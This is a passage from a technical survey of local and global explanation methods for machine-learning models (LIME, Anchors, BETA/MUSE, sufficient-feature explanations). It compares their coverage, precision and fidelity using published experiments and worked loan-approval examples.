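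Li and colleagues tested this with neural networks on several small regression datasets. The error on the inputs used for fitting rose steadily as the neighbourhoods widened. The error on new inputs always fell over some range of widths, and in most cases the gap between the two errors narrowed as the neighbourhoods grew. On data like these, the explanation fitted to the narrowest neighbourhood is not the most faithful one. However, the result concerns the average over all inputs, so any particular explanation may be much worse. In high dimensions, such as with images, neighbourhoods of practical size hardly overlap and the bound becomes useless.

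### Is there a correct neighbourhood?

These results suggest that some intermediate width is best, but finding it is hard. *BayLIME* (2020) states that no effective way exists to find the best settings, and that changing them can reverse an explanation. *OptiLIME* (2020) found that as LIME's width grows, its fit to the model falls but repeated runs agree more, so the choice depends on how much one values each. The width also can't be tuned once for a whole model if the model is complicated, and those are the models that need explaining. For three inputs to the same deep network, Gaudel and colleagues found best widths of 0.0001, 0.003 and 0.02, whereas a simple logistic model had the same best width for every input.

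The neighbourhood's location matters as well as its size. Laugel and colleagues think it should be centred on the nearest input that the model classifies differently, rather than on the input being explained. Their method searches outward for that point and samples around it, so the samples always include both sides of the boundary. For a model that predicts credit card defaults, they scored how well surrogates matched the model close to the original input, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. LIME averaged 0.67, LIME with a tuned width 0.70, and their method 0.85. Their method is an improvement if the user wants to know what would change the decision, but for an applicant far from the boundary, the formula describes people rather unlike them.

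Rasouli and Yu, in *EXPLAN*, want a neighbourhood to be realistic, compact and diverse, with equal numbers from each class. These aims can conflict, since a compact neighbourhood deep inside one class contains nothing from the other. Realism is hard to achieve even on its own. When Burger added random noise to five numerical features in census data, about 73% of the resulting records were physically impossible, for example with negative capital gains. Preserving the correlations between features didn't help. In another test on the same data, he changed how the samples were drawn for 250 inputs. The explanations' weights changed, but their fidelity on held-out samples didn't change comparably, so fidelity may not be enough to decide which explanation to prefer.

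Poyiadzi and colleagues accept that there may be no right level of locality, and propose showing the user surrogates over a range of radii. This is a good reply to part of the objection that local explanations are arbitrary because they depend on the chosen neighbourhood. If a weight keeps its sign from the smallest radius to the largest, that supports a general conclusion. If the sign flips, the user can see at what radius generalising becomes unsafe. A user shown only the surrogate for the default of 0.75 can't see whether or where the sign changes.

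But showing a range makes the explanation more complex. Ten formulas with six weights each give the reader sixty weights, and Poyiadzi and colleagues did not test whether people can use such a display. The range also covers only the radius, so whoever built the tool still chooses the centre, the shape and how realistic the samples are. The objection is strongest when nobody has said what the explanation is for. An applicant who asks about a small change in income has already specified most of the neighbourhood, and so has an auditor who asks about all of last year's applicants. Burger similarly says that different purposes call for different neighbourhoods.

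Some recent work at least makes the region explicit. *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) includes a radius r in its definition of a local explanation, and *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) recommends describing the region where an explanation is valid. In *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (Koriche, Lagniez and Tran, 2026), the user sets a number s that controls how tightly the samples cluster around the input. The formula must match the model's output exactly at that input, which LIME's need not do. The paper bounds the model's error on inputs that the formula scores the same as the original, meaning how far the model's outputs there differ from its output for the original. This error is at most (1 + e⁻ˢ)ᵏ times the formula's overall error on the samples, where k is the maximum number of non-zero weights. For five weights, the multiplier is 32 when all inputs are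 equally likely (s = 0), and about 1.3 when s is 3 and each feature has roughly a 5% chance of changing. The guarantee is therefore much stronger for narrow explanations than for broad ones.

Ribeiro and colleagues had suggested telling users how well each formula fits its samples. But that figure is an average, so users still cannot tell whether the formula applies to a new input. This problem led the same three researchers to replace formulas with rules.

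## Anchors: rules that state where they apply

Suppose a neural network classifies film reviews as positive or negative, and it labels "This movie is not bad" as positive. LIME explains this prediction with a linear formula that gives the word "not" a positive weight. A reader who applies that weight to a review containing "not good" will wrongly expect "not" to count in the film's favour. In *Anchors*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) use this example to argue that linear explanations have unclear coverage. Each formula is accurate for inputs near its own sentence, but readers can't tell how near an input must be, and their sense of the distance between two inputs may be quite different from LIME's measure.

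They replace the formula with an if-then rule, which they call an anchor. For the first review, if "not" and "bad" both appear, the network will almost always predict positive. For the second, "not" and "good" together lead to a negative prediction. Anyone can check whether a new review contains both words, and if it doesn't, the rule makes no prediction. With Anchors, the user fixes the precision and the coverage varies from one input to the next, whereas TREPAN's coverage is always 100% and its fidelity varies.

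### Setting the precision first

An anchor for an input x is a set A of conditions that all hold for x. To test it, the algorithm draws altered inputs z from a distribution D and runs the model f on them. The rule predicts f(x) for every input it covers. With prec(A) for its precision on inputs drawn from D and cov(A) for its coverage of them, the algorithm looks for the rule that solves

maximise cov(A) subject to Pr( prec(A) ≥ τ ) ≥ 1 − δ

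Ribeiro and colleagues set τ to 0.95 and δ to 0.05. With this τ, a rule can be wrong on up to 5% of the altered inputs it covers. δ is necessary because the algorithm can only estimate precision from samples, so a rule that seems to pass always has some chance of being below the threshold.

The distribution D depends on the kind of data. For a table, the algorithm keeps the values the rule mentions and takes the rest of the row from a real record. For text, it replaces the other words with words of the same part of speech, preferring those with similar meanings. For an image, it keeps some patches and lays a different image over the rest.

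### Building a rule one condition at a time

The search starts from the empty rule, which covers every input, and adds conditions until the precision is high enough. The loan model approves the young applicant with high income and low debt from the earlier example. We assume that D makes all eight types of applicant equally likely.

| Round | Candidate rule for approval | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
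| Start | No conditions | 50% | 100% |
| 1 | High income | 75% | 50% |
| 1 | Low debt | 75% | 50% |
| 1 | Young | 25% | 50% |
| 2 | High income and low debt | 100% | 25% |
| 2 | High income and young | 50% | 25% |

If the search picks high income in the first round, it adds low debt in the second and stops, because the rule now passes the threshold.

In practice, the search has to estimate these precisions, and each sample requires a run of the model. Ribeiro and colleagues treat this as a bandit problem, named after a gambler who faces several slot machines with unknown payouts. Each candidate rule is a machine, and each pull runs the model on one altered input that satisfies the rule. The pull counts as a win if the prediction stays the same. The algorithm keeps an upper and a lower bound on every candidate's precision, and repeatedly samples from the candidate with the best estimate and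 from whichever other candidate has the highest upper bound. It stops when that upper bound is no more than 0.1 above the best candidate's lower bound. A poor candidate such as "young" therefore uses few samples. High income and low debt have equal precision, so without the 0.1 tolerance their bounds might never separate.

The algorithm then samples from the winning rule until the lower bound on its precision is above τ, which makes the rule an anchor, or the upper bound is below τ, which means the rule needs another condition.

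This simple version can't undo a bad early choice, and it returns the first rule that passes even if a broader one exists. The full algorithm therefore keeps the ten best candidates in each round and returns the anchor with the highest coverage among those it finds. It drops any candidate that covers less than the best anchor so far, since adding conditions can't increase coverage. The search always ends, because a rule that lists every feature of x is perfectly precise, though nearly useless. Explanations took a few seconds to a few minutes.

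### The comparison with LIME

Ribeiro and colleagues first tested the rules on simulated users. They trained a logistic regression, an ensemble of 400 boosted trees and a small neural network on each of three datasets. The models predicted whether a person earns more than $50,000, whether a released prisoner is rearrested, or whether a loan goes bad. A simulated user then applied the explanation of one prediction to a separate test set.

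With an anchor, the user predicted only where the rule applied. With LIME, a "naive" user applied the formula to every test input. A second LIME user predicted only when the formula gave a probability above a cutoff, which the researchers tuned so that the user's precision matched the anchors'.

| Dataset and model | Anchor precision | Naive LIME precision | Anchor coverage | LIME coverage at equal precision |
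|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, logistic | 95.6% | 81.0% | 10.7% | 21.6% |
| Income, boosted trees | 96.2% | 81.0% | 9.7% | 20.2% |
| Income, neural network | 95.6% | 79.6% | 7.6% | 17.3% |
| Rearrest, logistic | 95.8% | 76.6% | 6.8% | 17.3% |
| Rearrest, boosted trees | 94.8% | 71.7% | 4.8% | 2.6% |
| Rearrest, neural network | 93.4% | 65.7% | 1.1% | 1.5% |
| Loans, logistic | 99.7% | 80.2% | 28.6% | 12.2% |
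| Loans, boosted trees | 99.3% | 79.9% | 28.4% | 9.1% |
| Loans, neural network | 96.7% | 77.0% | 16.6% | 5.4% |

The naive user's coverage is 100%, so the two precision columns compare a very broad use of explanations with a narrow one. The last two columns give a fairer comparison because their precision is equal. LIME covers more in five of those cases and anchors cover more in four, so rules do not generally cover more than formulas at the same precision. The advantage of rules is that the reader can see where they apply. The researchers could set LIME's cutoff only by looking at the test answers, and the right value ranged from 67% to 91%, so a real user would have had to guess it.

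A single anchor often covers very few inputs, as in the rearrest data. One remedy is to show several anchors that overlap as little as possible. Ten anchors chosen this way covered about half of the test inputs for the boosted trees on that dataset.

Even a narrow rule can expose a fault in a model. One anchor for the rearrest model predicted rearrest for unmarried black men with one to five previous offences whose crime was not against property. Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that the model would be unfair if courts used it for bail decisions. For a system that answers questions about pictures, one anchor was the word "What". Given a photo of a dog, the system answered "dog" to almost any question containing it, including "What toenail is paired in this flowchart?"

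### Two studies with human users

The same paper reports a study with 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine learning course. For the income and rearrest data, they first looked at ten of the model's predictions without explanations. They then predicted its output on ten new inputs, and did so again after seeing one explanation and after seeing two. For two pictures, they predicted a question-answering system's answers to 20 questions before and after seeing explanations. Each student used LIME for one dataset and one picture, and anchors for the others. Students could reply "I don't know", and the researchers told them to predict only if they were very confident. Coverage here is the share of inputs for which they made a prediction. The table gives the results after one explanation.

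| Task | Precision, LIME | Precision, anchor | Coverage, LIME | Coverage, anchor | Seconds, LIME | Seconds, anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 68.3% | 100.0% | 89.2% | 43.1% | 28.5 | 13.0 |
| Rearrest | 98.1% | 97.8% | 55.4% | 24.6% | 24.6 | 14.4 |
| Picture 1 | 57.5% | 93.0% | 71.5% | 31.9% | 8.6 | 5.4 |
| Picture 2 | 76.3% | 98.9% | 54.2% | 27.3% | 11.1 | 3.7 |

Students with anchors were faster and rarely wrong. On the first picture, students with LIME did worse than they had with no explanation (61.5%), although they made predictions far more often. The results were less one-sided after two explanations. On the income data, precision with anchors fell to 87.4%, slightly below LIME's 89.9%.

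Multiplying precision by coverage gives the rough share of all inputs that the students predicted correctly. This share was higher with LIME than with anchors on every task, and on the income data it was about 61% with LIME and 43% with anchors. But students with LIME also predicted about 28% of the income inputs wrongly, while students with anchors made no wrong predictions on that data. Anchors are therefore better if a wrong prediction is much worse than no prediction, and LIME may be better if the user has to decide every case.

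Hase and Bansal's study, *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested people under the second condition. They required a prediction on every input because they thought letting people abstain favours "overly niche explanations". They also balanced the inputs so that the model was right on half of them, as Poché and colleagues later did, and compared each person's accuracy before and after seeing explanations. The participants were 32 undergraduates, who worked with film reviews and the same income data.

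Anchors raised accuracy by 5.0 percentage points on the income data and 1.7 points on the reviews, and either gain could easily be due to chance. LIME raised it by a statistically significant 11.3 points on the income data and by 1.0 point on the reviews. So the study didn't reproduce the benefit of anchors that Ribeiro and colleagues found. But it doesn't refute their finding, because the margin of error for anchors on the income data was ±8.6 points, and a rule that applies to few inputs can do little to help someone who must answer questions about all inputs.

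In one test item, for example, the model judged "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" to be positive, and the anchor was the single word "bittersweet". Participants had to predict the output for "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events". The anchor doesn't apply to this sentence, so a careful reader can't use it to predict the model's answer, which was negative. In the first study, such a reader could have answered "I don't know".

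### The software looks for short rules

In *Nothing Else Matters*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) proposed an earlier version of the method that looked for the shortest sufficiently precise rule, reasoning that short rules are easier to read and tend to cover more. The 2018 paper made coverage the explicit goal, but Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2022) found in *A Sea of Words* that the standard software for text still minimises length. In *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023), they explain that coverage can take a lot of computation, and that a collection of texts to compute it on may not be available.

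The software also creates its altered texts more crudely than the paper describes. It replaces each word outside the rule with the placeholder "UNK" with probability one half. A rule with k words therefore holds in a fraction (1/2)ᵏ of the altered texts, whichever words they are, so the shortest rule always has the highest coverage. The one-word rules "great" and "bittersweet" get the same coverage, even though far more real reviews contain "great". A user therefore can't rely on the software to pick a rule that applies to many real reviews.

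Short rules can also leave out much of what the model does. Lopardo and Garreau (2022), in *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data*, built a classifier that labels a review positive if it contains "good", or if it contains both "not" and "bad". For a review with all three words, LIME gave weight to all three, whereas Anchors returned only "good". The rule is correct, but a reader doesn't learn from it that "not" and "bad" together also produce a positive label.

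When the model is very confident, many rules pass the threshold and the software picks among them more or less at random. Lopardo and colleagues compared anchors for a simple classifier of Yelp reviews with the words that most affected its predictions. The overlap, where 1 is a perfect match, averaged 0.35 over all positive reviews and 0.80 over those where the classifier was least confident.

### Coverage on more complex models

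Takemura and Inoue (2024), in *Generating Global and Local Explanations for Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods*, ran Anchors on single decision trees, random forests, and boosted trees built with LightGBM. Coverage was lower on the boosted trees than on the single trees for 12 of the 13 datasets on which Anchors finished.

| Dataset | Coverage, single tree | Coverage, random forest | Coverage, LightGBM | Average conditions, LightGBM |
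|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 26% | 36% | 1% | 93.6 |
| Taiwanese credit | 52% | 61% | 1% | 142.0 |
| Heart disease | 31% | 14% | 3% | 25.5 |
| Voting | 50% | 42% | 5% | 14.8 |

Takemura and Inoue suggest that the precision requirement may have forced Anchors to produce more specific rules for the more complex model. This is plausible but can't fully explain the result, because their own method, which builds rules from the splits inside the model's trees, produced much broader rules for the same LightGBM models. On the Taiwanese credit data, its rules averaged four conditions, with 98% precision and 34% coverage. On the heart data, they averaged 2.4 conditions, with 96% precision and 21% coverage. Both average precisions exceed the threshold Anchors had to meet, so for many inputs there was probably a short, broad and sufficiently precise rule that Anchors did not find.

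The way the experiment represented the data may also have contributed. The Taiwanese credit data have only 23 features, so a rule with 142 conditions must include several conditions on the same feature. In the 2018 paper, anchors for 400 boosted trees covered 9.7% of the income data instead of 1%. The low coverage therefore shows a limit of this search on these models, and is weaker evidence of how broad a precise rule could be.

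Anchors is also slow on language models. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *MAnchors*, ran it on a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters that classified the sentiment of film reviews. The rules had 4.3 conditions and 10% coverage on average, and each took more than eight minutes to find. Yu and colleagues cut this to about a minute by starting from a broad, imprecise rule saved from a similar review and adding conditions until it was precise enough. This lengthened the rules to 5.4 conditions on average and reduced coverage to 9%.

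### Borderline inputs get narrow rules

Coverage also varies between inputs to the same model. In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a model predicts that a married, blue-collar high-school graduate earns more than $50,000, with a probability of only 57%. Almost any change to this person's details reverses the prediction, so the anchor needs conditions on nine of the record's 12 features, including country, race, sex, age, education and occupation. The anchor shows that the prediction is fragile but gives very little information about anyone else, and Ribeiro and colleagues accept that a LIME formula may be more useful here.

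An anchor has to keep the prediction stable while everything outside it varies. For example, the lending model approves applicants with at least 11 favourable facts out of 21. Suppose the sampler leaves unfavourable facts alone and turns each favourable fact outside the rule into an unfavourable one with probability one half. An applicant with exactly 11 favourable facts loses approval if one of them changes, so the rule must include all 11. With 16 favourable facts, ten conditions are enough for 95% precision, and with all 21, seven are enough. The rule for the applicant with 21 favourable facts therefore holds in 1 of every 128 samples, compared with 1 of every 2,048 for the applicant with 11.

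This is unfortunate for people who want to understand a close decision, since applicants nearest the boundary have the most to gain from a small change. An anchor lists conditions that are enough to keep the decision as it is, but doesn't identify which change would reverse it.

### What the precision guarantee is worth

An anchor's precision guarantee applies only to inputs drawn from the distribution D. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) makes this dependence explicit by defining precision relative to a chosen distribution of inputs. Taking more samples makes the precision estimate more exact for that distribution, but doesn't help if real inputs are distributed differently.

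For tabular data, where the sampler reuses parts of real records, the guarantee held up well in the 2018 experiments. Precision on separate test sets was between 93.4% and 99.7%, against a target of 95%. The guarantee would be less reliable if the bank's future applicants differed from those in its records.

Anchors are less reliable for text. Lopardo and colleagues studied a classifier that labels a review positive only if it contains both "very" and "good". For a review with four uses of "very", the method correctly gave "very" and "good" as the anchor. When they added a fifth "very", the anchor usually shrank to "good" alone. The sampler removes each "very" independently with probability 1/2, so the chance that at least one of five remains is 1 − (1/2)⁵, or 96.9%, which is above the threshold. With four it is 93.8%, which is below. But many real reviews contain "good" without "very", and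 the classifier labels all of them negative. If 80% of real reviews containing "good" lacked "very", the rule's precision on them would be 20%.

Anchors can fail on tables too. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, describe a model that classifies animals. For a pit viper, Anchors returned the rule that an animal with no hair, milk, teeth or fins is a reptile. The same dataset includes a toad that meets all four conditions, and the model classifies it as an amphibian. (A rule with no exceptions at all needed six conditions for the same snake.)

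Ignatiev and colleagues used a logical solver to look for such exceptions among all possible inputs to boosted-tree models. On two of their five datasets, more than 99% of the anchors had at least one exception, and on two others more than 80% did. A reader should therefore not treat an anchor as a guarantee about every input it covers. But these figures don't show that the anchors are less precise than claimed. A rule with 95% precision is allowed exceptions, finding one doesn't show how common they are, and some of the inputs may combine feature values that never occur together.

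Exceptions also allow two anchors to contradict each other. With a precision threshold of 75%, "high income, so approve" and "high debt, so deny" would both be valid anchors for the loan model, yet both apply to an applicant with high income and high debt. Ribeiro and colleagues thought such conflicts unlikely at high precision, but Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025), in *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, found in tests that Anchors does not prevent them. If two rules have 95% precision on the same distribution, the inputs on which they conflict can't exceed 5% of their combined coverage. But a person in that overlap gets opposite answers from the two rules and can't tell from them which is right.

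A user with enough real inputs can check a rule by running the model on the inputs that meet the rule's conditions. This is hardest for narrow rules. To be 95% confident that a rule's precision is at least 95%, the user needs 59 covered inputs, and the model's prediction must match the rule's on all of them. Finding that many takes about 200 records at 28.6% coverage, the average for anchors on the logistic loan model, and more than 5,000 at the 1.1% average for the neural network on the rearrest data.

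## BETA: joining many narrow rules to cover the whole model

One anchor usually covers few inputs, but several together can cover many. A set of narrow, accurate rules should be both broad and faithful if it has enough rules to cover every input. Such a set is long, though, and the reader has to get through all the rules and work out which one applies.

*Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models* (Lakkaraju, Caruana and two co-authors, 2017) introduced BETA, which uses a single search to build a set of narrow rules that together cover the whole model. *Faithful and Customizable Explanations of Black Box Models* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2019) presented nearly the same method under the name MUSE and tested it further.

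### Rules in two levels

BETA arranges its rules in two levels. An outer condition defines a region, such as patients over 50, and the inner rules describe how the model classifies inputs in that region. If an input matches exactly one rule, BETA assigns that rule's class. If it matches none, BETA assigns a default class, the one the model most often gives to unmatched training examples. If it matches several, BETA uses the rule that agrees with the model most often.

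The candidates are combinations of conditions that hold for at least 1% of the data. From these, the search looks for the set of rules that maximises a weighted sum. Leaving out constants, this is

λ₁ × cover − λ₂ × disagreement − λ₃ × overlap − λ₄ × conditions − λ₅ × shared features

- Cover is the number of examples that match at least one rule.
- Disagreement adds up, over all rules, the examples that match the rule but get a different class from the model.
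- Overlap adds up, over all pairs of rules, the examples that match both.
- Conditions is the total number of conditions, counting an outer condition again for each inner rule under it.
- Shared features counts features that appear in both an outer condition and an inner rule, which would blur the two levels.

The user also sets hard limits, which in the MUSE experiments were 20 rules, five regions, and seven conditions in any outer or inner part.

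Finding the best set of rules is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it quickly in every case. BETA starts from the best single rule, then deletes rules or swaps in new ones for as long as the score improves by a minimum factor. It repeats this on the unused candidates and keeps the best result. The score is guaranteed to be at least about a fifth of the maximum, but this guarantee is so weak that the case for BETA rests on its experiments. To keep the score from going negative, the method adds a large constant for each penalty. An explanation with no rules receives all of these constants, which is enough to meet the guarantee unless coverage has an enormous weight.

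### Fidelity, length and readers

The main experiments explained a five-layer neural network that diagnoses depression, using records of about 33,000 people. With only five regions, BETA agreed with the network for about 85% of people, while LIME needed about 20 local models to do as well. MUSE and an earlier method with single-level rules, interpretable decision sets, had the highest fidelity for a given number of rules, but MUSE could use shorter rules. With an average of ten conditions per rule, MUSE's fidelity was about 80% (the BETA paper gives 85%), and the other methods needed at least 20 conditions per rule to match it. An explanation with 20 rules of ten conditions each would have 200 conditions and still disagree with the network for 15% to 20% of people.

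The rules covered 95% to 98% of the data, with 1% to 2% overlap. These figures partly reflect the tuning, because Lakkaraju and colleagues adjusted the weights only while the rules covered at least 95% of a validation set and no more than 5% of it matched several rules.

They also tested whether people could use the rules. Each of 33 participants saw one of three explanations of the depression network and answered five questions. In one question, participants had to say whether a 65-year-old woman was certain to be labelled healthy and, if not, what else would have to be true. Another 11 participants saw a version of MUSE whose regions used the features in the question, such as smoking and exercise.

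| Explanation | Correct answers | Average seconds |
|---|---|---|
| MUSE | 94.5% | 160.1 |
| Interpretable decision set | 89.2% | 231.1 |
| Ordered list of rules | 83.7% | 368.5 |
| MUSE, regions matched to the question | 98.3% | 78.3 |

The researchers marked the answers against the explanation rather than the network. The study therefore shows that people can read these rules, but someone who reads them perfectly will still mispredict the network wherever the rules do. The last row suggests that readers do better when they can pick the region they care about. The table omits LIME because people in a preliminary test found such questions almost impossible to answer with it, since they didn't know which local model applied where.

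High fidelity and coverage also don't ensure that the rules use the same features as the model. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) built a model that used race and gender to predict whether defendants were too risky to release on bail. They then changed MUSE so that it left out those two features and favoured earlier jail terms and missed court dates, which law students considered relevant. The resulting explanation had a fidelity of 98.2%, because other features carried much of the same information. Of the law students who saw the model's actual rules, 9.1% would have trusted it enough to deploy it, compared with 88% of those who saw the misleading explanation. Each group had only about ten students, but the difference is very large. When six other students could ask MUSE for regions defined by race or gender, only one trusted the model.

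### Leaving some inputs unexplained

BETA's default gives every input a prediction. Other designs let some inputs go without one in order to keep the rest accurate.

Li, Cummings and Mintz (2020), in *Optimal Local Explainer Aggregation for Interpretable Prediction*, start with many local explainers, each a small decision tree fitted to the model's outputs within a fixed distance of one data point. They then choose at most K of them to cover as many points as possible, requiring each to have a fidelity of at least φ in its own region. Because this condition applies to each explainer separately, high fidelity in some can't offset low fidelity in another. They write the choice as an integer program, a problem with yes-or-no variables that commercial solvers can solve exactly. As printed, though, the program doesn't make an explainer count every point in its region, so it can reach φ by skipping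 points that the explainer gets wrong, which a reader can't do.

They tested this on a random forest that classified 779 participants in a study of Parkinson's disease. For every K, their selection covered more people than a selection of anchors or the examples chosen by LIME's method. When the task was only to tell who had the disease, φ = 0.9 gave clearly higher fidelity than those methods, but 0.5 and 0.7 gave about the same. Single decision trees for the whole model still did at least as well on both fidelity and coverage.

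On a harder task with five classes, the single trees had a fidelity of about 70% across all participants, while the selected explainers reached 90% but covered only 40% to 50% of participants. So the explainers correctly predicted the forest's answer for 36% to 45% of all participants, compared with about 70% for the trees. Li and colleagues don't report how well the trees did on the participants whom the explainers covered. A tree that abstained at its least reliable leaves might also reach 90%.

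SRules, which Parrón Verdasco and García-Cuesta (2024) describe in *An Interpretable Rule Creation Method for Black-Box Models based on Surrogate Trees*, has no default. It builds a tree from the model's most important features, keeps the branches that pass a statistical test and a minimum precision, and leaves all other inputs unexplained. On average over six datasets and four kinds of model, it covered 60% of inputs with 10.8 rules. A recursive version, which runs the method again on the unexplained inputs, covered 73% with 16.7 rules.

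Later rules can add much less coverage than the first ones. For a CatBoost model (boosted decision trees) of chess endgames, an average of 3.2 rules covered 49% of positions, and the recursive version needed 16 to cover 90%. The first few rules therefore covered about 15% of positions each, and the additional ones about 3% each.

However, Parrón Verdasco and García-Cuesta score their rules against the true answers, not the model's. On the chess data, the 3.2 rules scored 99.5% on F1, a common measure of accuracy, while the CatBoost model scored 60.9%. This suggests that the rules fit the data much better than they fit the model, so they may predict chess endgames well without being a good explanation of the model.

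### What full coverage costs the bank

The loan model illustrates the downside of each additional rule. Every rule below has two conditions and perfect precision, and the last column adds "otherwise deny".

| Rules for approval | Conditions | Coverage without default | Fidelity with default |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% | 50% |
| Income and debt | 2 | 25% | 75% |
| Add income and age | 4 | 37.5% | 87.5% |
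| Add debt and age | 6 | 50% | 100% |

The second and third rules each add half as much coverage as the first, because all three cover the applicant with three favourable facts. The default covers the other half of the cases without adding any conditions. Without it, the bank would need three more rules for denial, for a total of 12 conditions. However, a rejected applicant learns from the default only that no rule for approval applied.

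Removing the overlap makes the rules longer. In BETA's format, the bank could split applicants by income. High-income applicants get approval if their debt is low, or if it is high and they are older. Low-income applicants get approval if their debt is low and they are older. No applicant now matches two rules, but the explanation has eight conditions instead of six.

### When two rules disagree

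Overlap is harmless in the loan table because all three rules lead to approval, but it matters when rules give different answers. *CFIRE* (Müller, Toborek and colleagues, 2025) combines local explanations into a set of rules for each class. In one example, the rules predict whether people will give blood. One rule predicts no donation for anyone who has given between 250 and 4,250 cubic centimetres in total. Another predicts a donation for anyone who has given between 1,250 and 8,500 and last gave one to four months ago. A person who has given 2,000 in total and last gave three months ago matches both rules.

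Müller and colleagues resolve such conflicts by following the more accurate rule. BETA does much the same, and so does *Consistent Sufficient Explanations and Minimal Local Rules* (2021), which combines the rules found for all the training examples into one global model. A reader can follow this procedure only if the explanation lists each rule's accuracy.

Even then, the more accurate rule can be the wrong one to follow. Suppose one rule covers 1,000 applicants and another covers 500, and each is wrong about 50, so their precisions are 95% and 90%. If they conflict on exactly the 50 applicants that the first rule gets wrong, following the first rule gives the wrong answer whenever they conflict. Sometimes neither rule is reliable where the two overlap. "High income, so approve" and "high debt, so deny" are equally precise on the loan model, but among applicants who match both, the model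 approves the older half and denies the younger half, so only a condition on age can settle these cases.

Putting the rules in a fixed order avoids conflicts, because only the first matching rule applies. But the reader has to check that no earlier rule matches, which may be why participants in the MUSE study were slowest and least accurate with the ordered list. *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* handles some conflicts inside its rules for language-model judges, by listing the concepts that the deciding concept outweighs.

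### How many rules a model needs

The number of rules can grow quickly when features interact. Suppose a bank approves applicants when an odd number of facts are favourable, and each fact is equally likely to be favourable or not. A rule that leaves out one fact is right only half the time, so every accurate rule must mention every fact. With n facts, describing all the approvals takes 2ⁿ⁻¹ rules of n conditions each, which is four rules for three facts and 512 for ten.

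Accepting some errors lets rules cover more cases, but not always enough. Suppose again that a bank approves applicants with at least 11 favourable facts out of 21, and that each fact is favourable half the time. Twenty perfectly precise rules for approval cover less than 1% of applicants. Lowering the required precision to 95% shortens each rule from 11 conditions to seven, but 20 rules still cover at most 16%.

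Müller and colleagues show that finding the smallest set of rules that matches a model on a given sample is NP-complete, so practical methods have to approximate. In their tests on 14 datasets, a version of Anchors with no limit on the number of rules did better than CFIRE on eight but needed up to three times as many rules.

Many real models have simpler behaviour than these banks. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* reports perfect fidelity with six rules for a graph network trained on an artificial dataset with a few repeating patterns. Yuan, Barr and colleagues (2022), in *Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets*, also found short explanations for most of their ten tabular datasets. They train a random forest to imitate the model and take from its branches every rule that meets a minimum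 fidelity. They then repeatedly pick the rule that covers the most examples not yet covered, and stop when the next rule would add less than 0.5%.

With a minimum fidelity of 85% per rule, about 15 rules were enough on nine of the ten datasets, and on most of them two conditions per rule gave full coverage. A single decision tree under the same limits needed longer rules to cover as much. But as Yuan and colleagues raised the minimum towards 90%, coverage fell sharply on all ten datasets, because the method found no sufficiently accurate rule for some examples.

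## Sufficient features: what can be proved about the tradeoff

When Yuan and colleagues required higher fidelity from each rule, coverage fell on all ten of their datasets. The definitions imply that it would fall for any model, but the size of the drop depends on the model.

### What follows from the definitions

Take a fixed class G of explanations, such as all rules with at most two conditions. Let P(c) be the best precision that any of them reaches with a coverage of at least c:

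P(c) = max { precision(g) : g ∈ G, coverage(g) ≥ c }

P(c) can never rise as c rises, since any rule that covers 60% of inputs is still allowed when only 50% is required.

A similar result holds for the worst-case error, which Rao defines as the largest difference between the explanation and the model on any input. Let E(R) be the smallest worst-case error that an explanation in G can achieve on a region R, and let R′ be a region that contains R. The best explanation for R′ has no larger a worst-case error on R than on R′, because every input in R is also in R′. So E(R) ≤ E(R′), and enlarging a region never reduces the smallest achievable worst-case error.

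Average fidelity can move in either direction. Suppose the best available explanation is wrong on 20 of the 100 inputs in a region, so its fidelity is 80%. If we add 900 easy inputs on which it is always right, it is wrong on 20 of 1,000 and its fidelity is 98%. Burger gives the general formula, in which the overall error is a weighted average of the errors in separate parts of the region:

overall error = Σ (share of inputs in part k) × (error in part k)

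Here that is 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 0%, or 2%. In his half-moons experiment, where the error was larger near the explained point, Burger also compared each surrogate with a constant guess, the model's average output on the samples used for fitting. On average, the surrogate's error was 74% lower than the constant's over all the samples, but only 26% lower close to the point. Conversely, a linear formula can be very accurate on the inputs that share the explained input's key features and still have a large overall error if it does badly elsewhere, as Koriche and colleagues point out.

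For every model, however, splitting the inputs into parts and choosing the best explanation in G for each part can't lower the average fidelity, because we could always choose the best global explanation for every part. At least one part must therefore have a local explanation that is at least as faithful as the best global one is over all the inputs. Other parts may not, like the 100 hard inputs in the example. The reader also has to read an explanation for each part instead of a single global one.

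None of this determines how steep the tradeoff is. If a bank approves everyone, one word explains every decision perfectly. At the other extreme, Rao shows that any explanation of a random function must have substantial error if it is much simpler than the function itself. For functions whose output changes at a limited rate, he finds that the complexity needed for a given accuracy grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions. Where a real model falls between these extremes is an empirical question.

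### Features that settle the output

Much of the theory concerns a simple kind of explanation, a set of features that is enough to determine the output. For an input x, a set S of features is sufficient if

f(x_S ; z_rest) = f(x) for every possible input z

where the features in S keep their values from x and all others take their values from z. An abductive explanation, also called a sufficient reason, is a sufficient set from which one cannot remove any feature without losing sufficiency. For the young applicant with high income and low debt, income and debt form an abductive explanation, since the loan model approves whatever the applicant's age.

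An abductive explanation has to hold for every possible input, however unlikely, so a single counterexample can force it to include another feature. This often makes abductive explanations too long to use. *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (Koriche and Bounia, 2026) cites psychological research suggesting that people can handle only four or five interacting variables at once.

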